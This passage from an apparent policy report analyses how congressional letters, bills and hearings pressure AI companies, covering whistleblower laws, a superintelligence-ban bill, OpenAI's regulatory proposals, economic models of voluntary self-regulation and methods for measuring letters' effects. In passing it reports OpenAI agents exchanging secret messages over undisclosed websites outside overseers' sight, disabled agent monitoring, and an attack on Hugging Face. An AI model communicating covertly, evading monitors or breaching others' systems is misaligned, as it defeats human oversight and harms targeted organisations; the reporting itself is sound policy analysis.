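Huang, by then reinstated, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and faced more than three hours of hostile questions from both parties. Jim Banks, a Republican, held up a letter that he and Elizabeth Warren had written to Huang a year earlier, warning of the risks. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, many senators doubted that Huang had only just understood how serious the problem was. Pete Ricketts, another Republican, reminded Huang that he had personally told members of the committee that chip smuggling was not an issue.

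The letter from Banks and Warren made it much harder for Huang to plead ignorance a year later. But it proved only that someone had told him of a general risk. To show that he had ignored a particular diversion of chips, the senators would have needed evidence that he knew about it.

A legislator who may want to use a letter this way later should name the danger precisely, write to the person who could prevent it, and keep proof that the letter arrived. It also helps to ask what the company will do about the danger, because a reassuring answer may become as useful as the warning, as Ricketts's question showed. Casar's letters meet most of these conditions. On 10 August 2026, 29 members of Congress wrote to Altman about someone disconnecting the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. If the agents cause another serious incident after that happens, a committee can ask him what he did after the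 letter was sent.

### Are the letters mostly for show?

Mother Jones argues that such inquiries achieve little. In September it called Hawley's investigation a mild concession to growing opposition to the AI industry, not a path to meaningful regulation. It pointed out that OpenAI had already delayed its answers to House members, that most AI bills had not reached a committee vote, and that Congress was in effect leaving the companies to police themselves. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but its argument does not depend on the lawsuit.

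Events over the next few weeks mostly supported the prediction that OpenAI would not cooperate. Altman stayed away from the hearing, and no answer to Hawley's questions appeared. A senator gets much of the political benefit of an investigation on the day he announces it, even if he never receives a document.

But Mother Jones judged the letters by whether they could replace regulation, which they cannot. The headline of Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) was more reasonable, describing the investigation as important but "only a start". The letters produced a precise list of what OpenAI and Anthropic would not tell Congress voluntarily. Anyone drafting a later subpoena can copy the list, and it also helps in arguing for a law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations including Consumer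 Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Casar had published a good example of this two weeks earlier.

The reply holds only if somebody uses the list. A legislator who sends an angry follow-up, gets a day of coverage and then drops the subject has produced only publicity, whatever their intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic would also learn that they can safely ignore a second letter.

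### What changes in January 2027

The House members with the longest list of unanswered questions have had no way to compel answers, but their party takes control of the House on 3 January 2027. A request for hearings like the one Johnson did not act on would then go to a Democratic Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries.

Casar does not gain subpoena power himself, because he chairs a caucus rather than a committee. He will need to convince a committee chair that two agent incidents from the previous summer deserve time alongside the other subjects Democrats want to investigate. Nvidia is a strong competing subject. Warren, who is on course to chair the Senate Banking Committee, has already raised new lines of inquiry, as have several House Democrats in statements that Hendrix and Jackson have collected. Ramirez, who led the letter to Johnson with Casar, is seeking to chair the Homeland Security Committee's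 oversight subcommittee, where she would be well placed to take up the questions about the agents.

Hawley will lose his subcommittee, and his investigation will continue only if a Democrat wants it to. Kim is one obvious candidate, since he was the senior Democrat at the September hearing, where he argued that voluntary measures were not enough. A new chair could begin by sending OpenAI the questions that Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal all asked in some form, setting a short deadline and stating plainly that a subpoena will follow. OpenAI might then answer simply because that would be less trouble than resisting.

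The change has limits, because punishing someone who defies a subpoena still depends largely on federal prosecutors. They will work for President Trump, and a company that expects his protection may fight the subpoena.

Casar seems to have adjusted his methods already. On 30 November he and 36 other House Democrats wrote to Google about its reported plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for their students. This time they also wrote to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel answers. Twenty-five incoming members of the House endorsed the letter to Google, so the company knew from the start how many of its critics would be in the majority five weeks later.

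## Turning a letter into a bill

A company that dismisses a letter may later face the same demand in a bill. Letters can also supply facts for a bill that nobody has drafted yet. But they can work against a bill too, because a company that grants part of a request weakens the case for a law. This last effect is hard to observe because the result is a law that Congress never passed, so an economic model is more helpful here than examples.

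### From questions about contracts to a whistleblower bill

The legislators who wrote to OpenAI in the summer of 2024 asked whether its contracts stopped staff from reporting dangers. On 15 May 2025 Chuck Grassley, who had sent one of those letters, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792). Brian Schatz, who had signed another, was among the five original co-sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

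The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and contractors for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The bill defines a violation as a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This wider definition matters because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

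A worker could report to a regulator, the police, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. Anyone punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, sue before a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs.

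California moved faster. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, has whistleblower rules that took effect in January 2026. They cover employees of the most advanced developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they mainly protect reports of catastrophic risks or of breaches of SB 53 itself. Both texts deal with most of what the legislators had raised:

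| Raised with OpenAI in 2024 | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement agreements | Leaves them legal, but no contract can waive the right to report | Bars contracts that prevent a protected report |
| Keeping critics out of share sales | Probably forbidden if the company did it because of a protected report, even to someone who had left | Bars retaliation, though its effect on former staff is less certain |
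| A hotline for concerns | Protects internal reports but requires no hotline | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it |
| Reporting to federal authorities without the company's consent | Protected | Protected |
| Which document prevails if a handbook and a contract conflict | The Act overrides both | Neither may prevent a protected report |

S. 1792 protects people who go to the authorities but not people who go to the press. A former employee who criticised OpenAI in a newspaper, the kind of case the senators began with, would be no safer than before. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes barring employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports, and protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

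SB 53 is stronger on contracts because it forbids the clause itself, even if no one has been punished. But it doesn't cover contractors or engineers outside the safety team who notice a problem. A good federal law would combine the wide coverage of S. 1792 with California's rules on contracts and anonymous reporting channels.

### How much the letters contributed

The bill had many other causes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) begins with Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who put nearly $2 million in shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He was also one of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the open letter of June 2024, which complained that existing law did not protect people who warn of risks that are not yet illegal. The bill's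 "substantial and specific danger" clause addresses that complaint more directly than it addresses anything the senators asked.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the whistleblowers who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill. Grassley had been working on whistleblower laws for decades, so he may have needed little prompting. The bill, S. 1792, takes its complaint procedure and burden of proof from a law for airline workers. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a series of industry-specific protections that goes back to nuclear energy in 1978.

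The letters did not turn up much new evidence. Still, the sponsors justified the bill by citing the problem the letters had addressed, that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements deter staff from approaching the government, including Congress (Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). The letters probably did more to familiarize a few senators with the problem, and to show who else cared about it, than to prove that it existed.

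Other legislators have also moved from letters to legislation. Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI with Elizabeth Warren in August 2024, published a draft AI law with Obernolte in June 2026. The draft included independent safety audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Mark Warner asked ten companies about outside testing and past security incidents in 2023. Three years later, in July 2026, he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing the most advanced models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

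S. 1792 has not become law. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and in late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt seems to have failed, since Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

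A legislator who already has a bill in mind can make the letter more useful for drafting by asking for the exact wording of a contract clause and the number of people bound by it. The drafter can use the wording to decide what to prohibit, and colleagues can use the number to judge whether the problem is worth their time. A company can answer "Will you confirm that you do not silence staff?" without providing either.

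### The Sanders and Casar bill

In a letter on 10 August 2026, Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. He and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act 24 days later, on 3 September, citing the same three company promises that Sanders had quoted in the letter (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

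Casar did not wait for full answers to his own letters either, having sent his follow-up questions only the day before the announcement. The announcement relied on what investigators had already found about OpenAI's agents, such as the secret messages the agents had exchanged. The bill therefore came from the demand in Sanders's letter and drew little on the companies' replies.

The House version would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or deploy one that had not yet been released, until the department was fully staffed and had written its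 safety rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban what it calls precursor characteristics of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

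The bill improves on the letter as a way to get a pause because it would bind every developer above the threshold, including Google, and would set its own test instead of relying on the companies' policies. But a ban on modifying models would need an exception for safety fixes, because retraining is one way to repair a dangerous model. The pause could also last for years, because it couldn't end until Congress funded a whole department.

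The sponsors had trouble with definitions too. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that superintelligence was already on sale, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release of Astra the beginning of artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people in most fields. The House bill avoids this problem, at least for now, by using the word "surpasses". One benefit of drafting a bill, even one with little chance of passing, is that sponsors have to settle such points, which Sanders did not have to do in his letter.

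The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for something more measured. Neither chamber's version had become law by early November, and both will lapse on 3 January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the new majority to put a pause at the top of its agenda. But Democrats will have 56 senators, short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and President Trump has signed an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

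### Hawley's proposals on liability

Josh Hawley prefers to let people sue AI companies. In June 2023, eight days after he and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, the two senators introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. The bill covered what AI systems generate, not leaked models, so it almost certainly did not come from the letter. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected.

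Hawley's broader proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Richard Durbin in September 2025, six weeks after opening his investigation of Meta's chatbots. It would treat AI systems as products and let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and people who were harmed sue a developer for careless design, failing to warn of a danger or breaking an express promise about the product. It has not become law either. Hawley argued for liability again at his hearing on rogue agents in September 2026.

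Product liability fits harm from chatbots better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and had not sold that use of them to anyone. A bill meant to cover such attacks should cover them explicitly. If Congress passed a liability law, letters that warn of a danger would become more powerful, because plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

### What OpenAI asked Congress to require

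Six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI called for much milder mandatory national rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal. The bill is unlikely to have been the main reason, because OpenAI was also under pressure over its agents. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* mentions a Reuters report that the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication.

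Chris Lehane wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory incident reporting, but only for the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also supported a duty to notify victims promptly in writing if a model gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys what those controls protect. That duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that leave covert messages on a public website without breaking into anything.

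He named no federal bill at first. On 15 September he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The act would also require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

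OpenAI would have to change less than this list suggests. SB 53 already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's own blueprint of June 2026 proposed writing SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law. The audits and the duty to notify victims would require further changes. OpenAI would also benefit, because Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive still needs checking.

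Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, Lehane's proposal would not require OpenAI to get government approval before a release. He wrote that the company would slow or stop when it could not sufficiently safeguard a system, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient until there were shared standards.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Brockman went somewhat further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from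 its internal code.

Critics close to the White House say the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's exemption for small developers addresses much of this criticism, though not for a company about to grow into the top group.

A legislator could get a specific position from OpenAI by sending it the text of the FRONTIER Act and asking which sections it supports as written, which it would change, and how. OpenAI could refuse to answer, but the legislator could quote any answer it gave if its lobbyists later took a different position.

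### Acting early to avoid a law

Most companies would rather not have a law at all, and they can sometimes prevent one by doing part of what it would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, an economic study of pollution. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. If companies have already cleaned up enough, consumers have too little to gain from lobbying, so no law follows. The economists also found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and they took larger membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

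Suppose that a law would cost an AI company 100, and that a voluntary measure costs 15 and cuts the chance of the law from 40 to 10 percent. The company still pays the full 100 if the law passes. Compare this with a bill that had only a 5 percent chance to begin with:

| | Law has a 40% chance | Law has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 40 | 5 |
| Expected cost of acting | 15 + 10 = 25 | At least 15 |
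| Better choice | Act, and save 15 | Do nothing, and save at least 10 |

In general, the measure is worth paying for if it costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by how much the measure reduces the law's chance of passing. Here that chance would have to fall by more than 15 percentage points, which is impossible if it starts at 5 percent.

This is why a letter needs a credible bill behind it. A committee chair's signature, or signatures from both parties, can persuade a company that a law is more likely than it had thought. Bad publicity can also help, but with a 5 percent chance of a law, acting makes sense only if refusing would do more than 10 in damage to the company's reputation. Sanders's call for a pause was close to the case in the right-hand column, except that complying would have been far more expensive.

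The company must also believe that acting will make the law less likely. A vague letter won't convince it, because the company can't tell what would satisfy the signatories. Neither will a letter from someone who will push the bill regardless. An explicit offer to drop the bill could count as coercion, so legislators are safer describing the harm the bill addresses and letting companies infer that less harm would mean less support for it.

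The calculation changes when a company has rivals, because a law usually binds the whole industry. Suppose that five companies face the 40 percent chance of a law, and each company's safety measure lowers that chance by six points. A company acting alone would spend 15 to save an expected 6, so it does nothing. If all five act, the chance falls by 30 points, and each company spends 15 to save an expected 30. Companies therefore have a reason to make promises jointly, as six technology executives did at the White House in September 2026, and a legislator has a reason to write to all of them at once.

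### When the public gains or loses

Whether the public benefits depends on how much of the law's protection the voluntary measure provides. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 200 and the measure would prevent 60. If the company does nothing, the public has a 40 percent chance of getting 200, or 80 on average. If it acts, the public has a 90 percent chance of getting 60 and a 10 percent chance of getting 200, or 74 on average. The company is 15 better off and the public is 6 worse off. With these chances, the measure must prevent about 67, a third of what the law would, for the public to break even.

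Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett were more optimistic. They found conditions in which a voluntary measure benefits everyone, because campaigning for a law is expensive and consumers who are offered too little can still fight for one. In the example, the public would be better off if the voluntary measure spared it a campaign costing more than 6.

That reasoning is weaker for AI safety than for pollution. Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions more easily than they can check a laboratory's internal controls, so the public may accept a measure worth 20 believing it is worth 80. A company can also withdraw its measure after the bill dies. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, less than three years after making it. And a voluntary measure does not constrain developers that never adopt it.

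Voluntary action is still better in some cases. Meta restricted its chatbots for teenagers within weeks of the public outcry in 2025, while the GUARD Act was still waiting for a full Senate vote more than a year later. A company can also correct a clumsy measure in days, but Congress may take years to amend a law. If a bill has almost no chance of passing, even a modest voluntary measure is a gain.

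A legislator can accept the measure without giving up the bill. The legislator can keep the bill moving until someone outside the company has confirmed that the measure works, or rewrite the bill to require what the best companies already do. A company that has already spent its 15 would lose little from such a law, and might even support it if it made rivals spend 15 too.

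## Judging whether a letter changed anything

A company that adopts a safety measure after receiving a letter may have been about to adopt it anyway. To claim credit, a legislator needs some idea of what the company would have done without the letter. Since nobody can observe that directly, the best substitute is to record exactly what happened after the letter and then look for explanations other than the letter.

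### Six results

People who say that a letter "worked" may mean any of six things:

1. The company replied to the legislator. A comment to a reporter is weaker, because it seldom addresses the questions.
2. The company disclosed something that outsiders did not know.
3. The company made a promise that went beyond its existing policy.
4. The company changed what it does, for example by training a chatbot to refuse a topic it used to discuss.
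5. Someone independent examined the change and confirmed it.
6. The change lasted. A reasonable standard is that it is still in force a year later and has survived the release of a new model.

These results need not come in order. Meta changed its chatbots in 2025 without publishing a reply to the senators, while OpenAI answered five senators within nine days in 2024, largely by restating its policies. Information may be enough for a legislator drafting a bill, but one who asked for safer chatbots has achieved little until the chatbots behave differently. Independent confirmation of companies' claims is rare. Even the Brennan Center, which scored the companies' replies to Mark Warner about fake election content, accepted their claims without checking them.

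### Four tests of cause

**Was the step already planned?** In January 2008 the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to 136 colleges with endowments of at least $500 million, asking about their spending and student aid. The committee itself noted that Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth had announced more aid before it published the letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2008), so the letter cannot explain their decisions. But the committee had held a hearing on endowments the previous September, and the three colleges may have been responding to that. Evidence that a step was planned before a letter is therefore evidence that the letter didn't cause it, but doesn't rule out other political pressure.

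**Does the company's action match the request in detail?** Many people want AI companies to be more transparent, so a company that publishes a longer safety report could be responding to any of them. If a legislator asks for a table of outside testers, model versions and dates, and the company publishes exactly that a month later, coincidence is much less likely. Even then, the legislator may have taken the idea from a campaign group that was also lobbying the company.

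**What other pressures was the company under at the time?** The timeline of changes to chatbots suggests that a lawsuit, a news report or a rival's announcement may explain the timing of a change better than the letter does. The letter could still have been one of several causes, or have brought the change forward by a few weeks. Either effect has some value, but much less than if the letter had caused the change on its own.

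**Did companies that got no letter do the same?** In August 2025, ten senators wrote about chatbots only to Meta, but OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. When companies act alike whether or not they received a letter, something else has probably led the whole industry to change. But this comparison can understate a letter's effect, because a company may read a letter to its rival and act before it receives one itself. It can also overstate the effect, because legislators tend to write to companies in trouble, which have more reasons than others to change.

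### The main cases compared

The four tests in this table concern the last result in each row:

| Letter | Results | Already planned? | Matches the request? | Other pressures | Companies without a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner to 26 signatories of the Munich accord, May 2024 | Replies from most; some new information | No, companies wrote the answers for him | Partly, with few figures | Coming US election | The one signatory he left out reported nothing |
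| Five senators to OpenAI, July 2024 | Reply; early access for government testers, which the government confirmed and which lasted | Yes, talks were under way | Yes | Whistleblowers and press reports | Anthropic made a similar agreement |
| Padilla and Welch to three chatbot makers, April 2025 | No published reply; Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Unknown | No, they asked only for information | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry, a state law and a bill | OpenAI also added protections for teenagers |
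| Ten senators to Meta, August 2025 | No published reply; limits on romantic chats with teenagers, later tightened | Partly, Meta had already deleted the rules that allowed them | Yes | Press, attorneys general and critical tests | OpenAI added different protections |
| British parliamentarians to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Comment to the press; the name of one outside tester | Unknown | Partly, without dates | A reporter's questions | No comparison available |
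| Warner to 17 companies on deepfakes, March 2026 | No published reply; OpenAI extended its watermarking | Probably in part | Partly, the watermark is invisible | Coming midterms | Unknown |
| Sanders to three companies, August 2026 | No published reply and no pause | – | – | – | – |
| Casar and colleagues to OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | Replies; new information, mainly from Anthropic | Unknown | Yes, on Anthropic's experiments | Press, regulators and METR's investigation | No comparable company |

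The 2024 letter to OpenAI was followed by the best results in the table, but the case that it caused them is one of the weakest. There is a stronger case that the senators' letter to Meta led to the limits on romantic chats. The case that letters led companies to provide information is stronger still, since a company that answers a specific question usually does so because someone asked.

The last column is the least satisfactory because nobody chose comparison companies in advance. Economists studying other industries have had better comparisons.

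### Drug and oil companies under political pressure

In 1993 American drug companies feared that President Clinton's health reform would bring in price controls. Many promised to keep their price rises at or below inflation, and their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the promise jointly. The department refused on 1 October. In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram (2006) examined the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs. They found 162 price changes between April and October 1993, of which 82 were rises of between 4.15 and 4.25 percent. Before then, no more than one or two changes had ever fallen in that range.

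Ordinary changes in cost or demand could hardly produce such a cluster, so it is strong evidence that companies coordinated. But they seem to have interpreted their promise loosely. Annual consumer price inflation had not exceeded 4 percent since July 1991, and the only relevant figure that Ellison and Wolfram could match to 4.2 percent was the 1992 rise in producer prices for drugs.

They also compared companies by their exposure to regulation. Those that earned more from drugs for the elderly were more exposed, because the government could act through Medicare, its health insurance for older people. These companies were more likely to settle on a 4.2 percent price increase, though the estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. In 1992 the same companies had been more likely than others to raise prices by more than that, so they were probably not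 just cautious by habit.

The effect was weaker on the prices buyers paid after negotiating discounts. Ellison and Wolfram had those prices only for antibiotics, and found some clustering but nothing as stark. They suggest that the companies may have cared mostly about appearances, since list prices are public and discounts usually are not. An AI company could likewise improve its public model cards without changing its internal testing. Still, the restraint seems to have lasted after Congress shelved the reform in September 1994, since there is little evidence that the most affected companies raised prices faster afterwards.

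When a whole industry responds, it is hard to find a company to compare with the rest. In the earlier paper *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram had trouble telling companies apart in 1993, perhaps because most had made the pledge. Joint promises by AI companies, such as the White House accord of September 2026, create the same problem.

Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, avoided part of this problem by comparing products as well as companies. They used the amount of television coverage of the 1979 oil crisis as a measure of political pressure. When coverage was heavy, the major American oil companies held down their prices for home heating oil relative to those of less visible companies, but did not do so for residual fuel oil, a heavier product that electric utilities bought. Voters pay for heating oil directly, so political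 pressure explains the pattern better than a general change in the companies' costs. Ellison and Wolfram caution that prices may have influenced the coverage.

Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1989) argue in *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis* that American oil companies raised prices less than foreign ones did to make government action less likely. In *Regulation via Threats* (1990), they found that large companies showed less restraint when the government was busy with other issues, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them another explanation for high prices. If AI companies behave similarly, a letter will have less effect when Congress is preoccupied with something else.

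None of these studies isolates the effect of a letter. The drug companies also faced a president's plan to reshape their market, and by one measure their shares fell more than 40 percent relative to the stock market in the year his task force was working on it. Few letters to AI companies have been backed by comparable pressure.

### Letters to colleges and government agencies

A search turned up no study that measures whether congressional letters change what companies do, though one may exist. Some research on Congress and companies is about investors' reactions instead. For example, Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* describes evidence that a hostile reception for a high-status witness can help the stock of the witness's company.

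The closest match is *Running on the "Status Treadmill"?* (Ciarimboli 2017), which compared 30 wealthy private colleges' replies to the 2008 letter with their replies to a similar one in 2016. On average, the colleges spent 4.40 percent of their endowments in 2006–07, before the first letter, and 4.48 percent in 2014–15. In both years only about a fifth reached 5 percent, the minimum that private foundations must spend and that some critics wanted to impose on colleges. Ciarimboli credits the 2008 letter with indirectly prompting substantial changes in financial aid, but the study had no comparison group, and a severe recession fell between the two years. Colleges with endowments just under $500 million, which did not get the 2008 letter, would have made a good comparison.

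Political scientists have much better records of letters to government agencies than of letters to AI companies. *Legislator Advocacy on Behalf of Constituents and Corporate Donors* (Powell, Judge-Lord and Grimmer, 2021) analyses 6,230 letters sent between 2000 and 2018 to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets and gas pipelines. Legislators wrote nearly 45 percent of the letters on behalf of for-profit companies and about 35 percent for individual constituents. A legislator who received $200,000 from the energy sector was twice as likely to write in support of an energy company as one who received nothing. The study does not measure whether the commission did what the legislators asked.

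Even if it had, the commission would be a poor guide to how a company behaves. Congress oversees agencies and can influence their budgets, so officials have a strong incentive to reply. (The energy commission raises its own revenue, which makes it more independent than most.) Companies lack that incentive, so letters to them depend much more on publicity. Most letters to agencies escape public notice.

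Congress may have only modest influence even over agencies. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, meaning money that agencies should not have paid or paid in the wrong amount. They compared agencies that Congress had called to hearings on the subject with agencies it had not. After a hearing, the share of payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and 0.17 for individual programmes. The average programme's rate in 2021 was 5.9 percent, so the improvement was small. A second statistical method, which avoids a known bias in the first, did not show a substantial effect. Ban and Hill could not estimate the effect of letters, because only 80 of the 34,419 contacts between legislators and agencies in their data concerned payments.

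They also found that the measured rate tended to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies looked harder for mistakes. Similarly, an AI company that reports more incidents after a letter may be monitoring its models better, so researchers should record how the company looks for incidents as well as how many it finds.

### Why published letters can mislead

Anyone who relies on press releases will probably overestimate how often letters work. Suppose legislators send 100 letters and 10 change something. If the legislators announce all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, outsiders will see a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%.

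The public record can also understate the effect of letters. A company may fix a problem after a private letter without either side ever mentioning it. Legislators who mainly want attention have a strong reason to publish their letters, so published letters may be less effective on average than private ones.

Missing replies create a similar problem. Of the 53 colleges that Ciarimboli wanted to study, only 13 had both of their replies online. Requests to the others brought the total to 30, but several colleges refused, some could not find their replies, and some never answered. Colleges that were proud of their replies may have been more willing to share them. The energy commission, by contrast, keeps meticulous records, and researchers can request an agency's letters under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does not cover Congress or AI companies.

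### A study that could give a better answer

A complete register of letters to AI companies would remove much of this bias. *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), is a partial model. It lists selected letters, subpoenas and reports concerning nonprofits since 2023, with the date and the committee or member responsible, but leaves out the responses. ICNL (2025) counted at least 85 investigations and more than 150 actions since January 2025, which suggests that the volume is manageable.

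A register for AI would also need the replies and a record of what each company did next. Researchers could build it in five steps:

1. Collect every letter since September 2022, including those that got no answer. Ask legislators and companies for unpublished letters, or at least for how many there were.
2. Split each letter into separate requests. For each one, record what it asks for, who signed, the deadline, and whether a hearing or bill was pending.
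3. Establish what the company was already doing, using dated copies of its policies and model cards.
4. Before looking at the outcome, choose companies that make similar products but received no letter.
5. Check all the companies for the six results after six months and again after two years. The people who check should not know which companies received the letter.

Two people should code each record independently, because even trained coders disagree. When Powell and colleagues tested this on 2,500 records from the Environmental Protection Agency, the coders' agreement score was 0.78, rising to 0.9 for records they had not marked as uncertain. Researchers should also group letters about the same event. Senator Richard Lugar sent the energy commission 19 letters opposing the same pipeline in a single Congress, and these should not count as 19 separate tests of whether letters work. Researchers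 should likewise group the letters to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face.

Even with a register, legislators' choice of whom to write to would remain a problem. A legislator could solve it by choosing at random. Suppose 20 AI companies do not say who tests their models. The legislator picks ten at random and writes to them privately, then writes to the other ten six months later. Just before sending the second batch, the legislator's staff count how many companies in each group have started naming their testers.

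With so few companies, this method would detect only a large effect. If six of the first ten now name their testers and three of the other ten do, the result would be weak evidence, because the draw alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time even if the letter had no effect. Eight against two would be much more convincing, since chance would produce a gap at least that wide only about 2 percent of the time. The first ten letters would have to stay private for the whole six months, so the method suits routine questions better than urgent ones.
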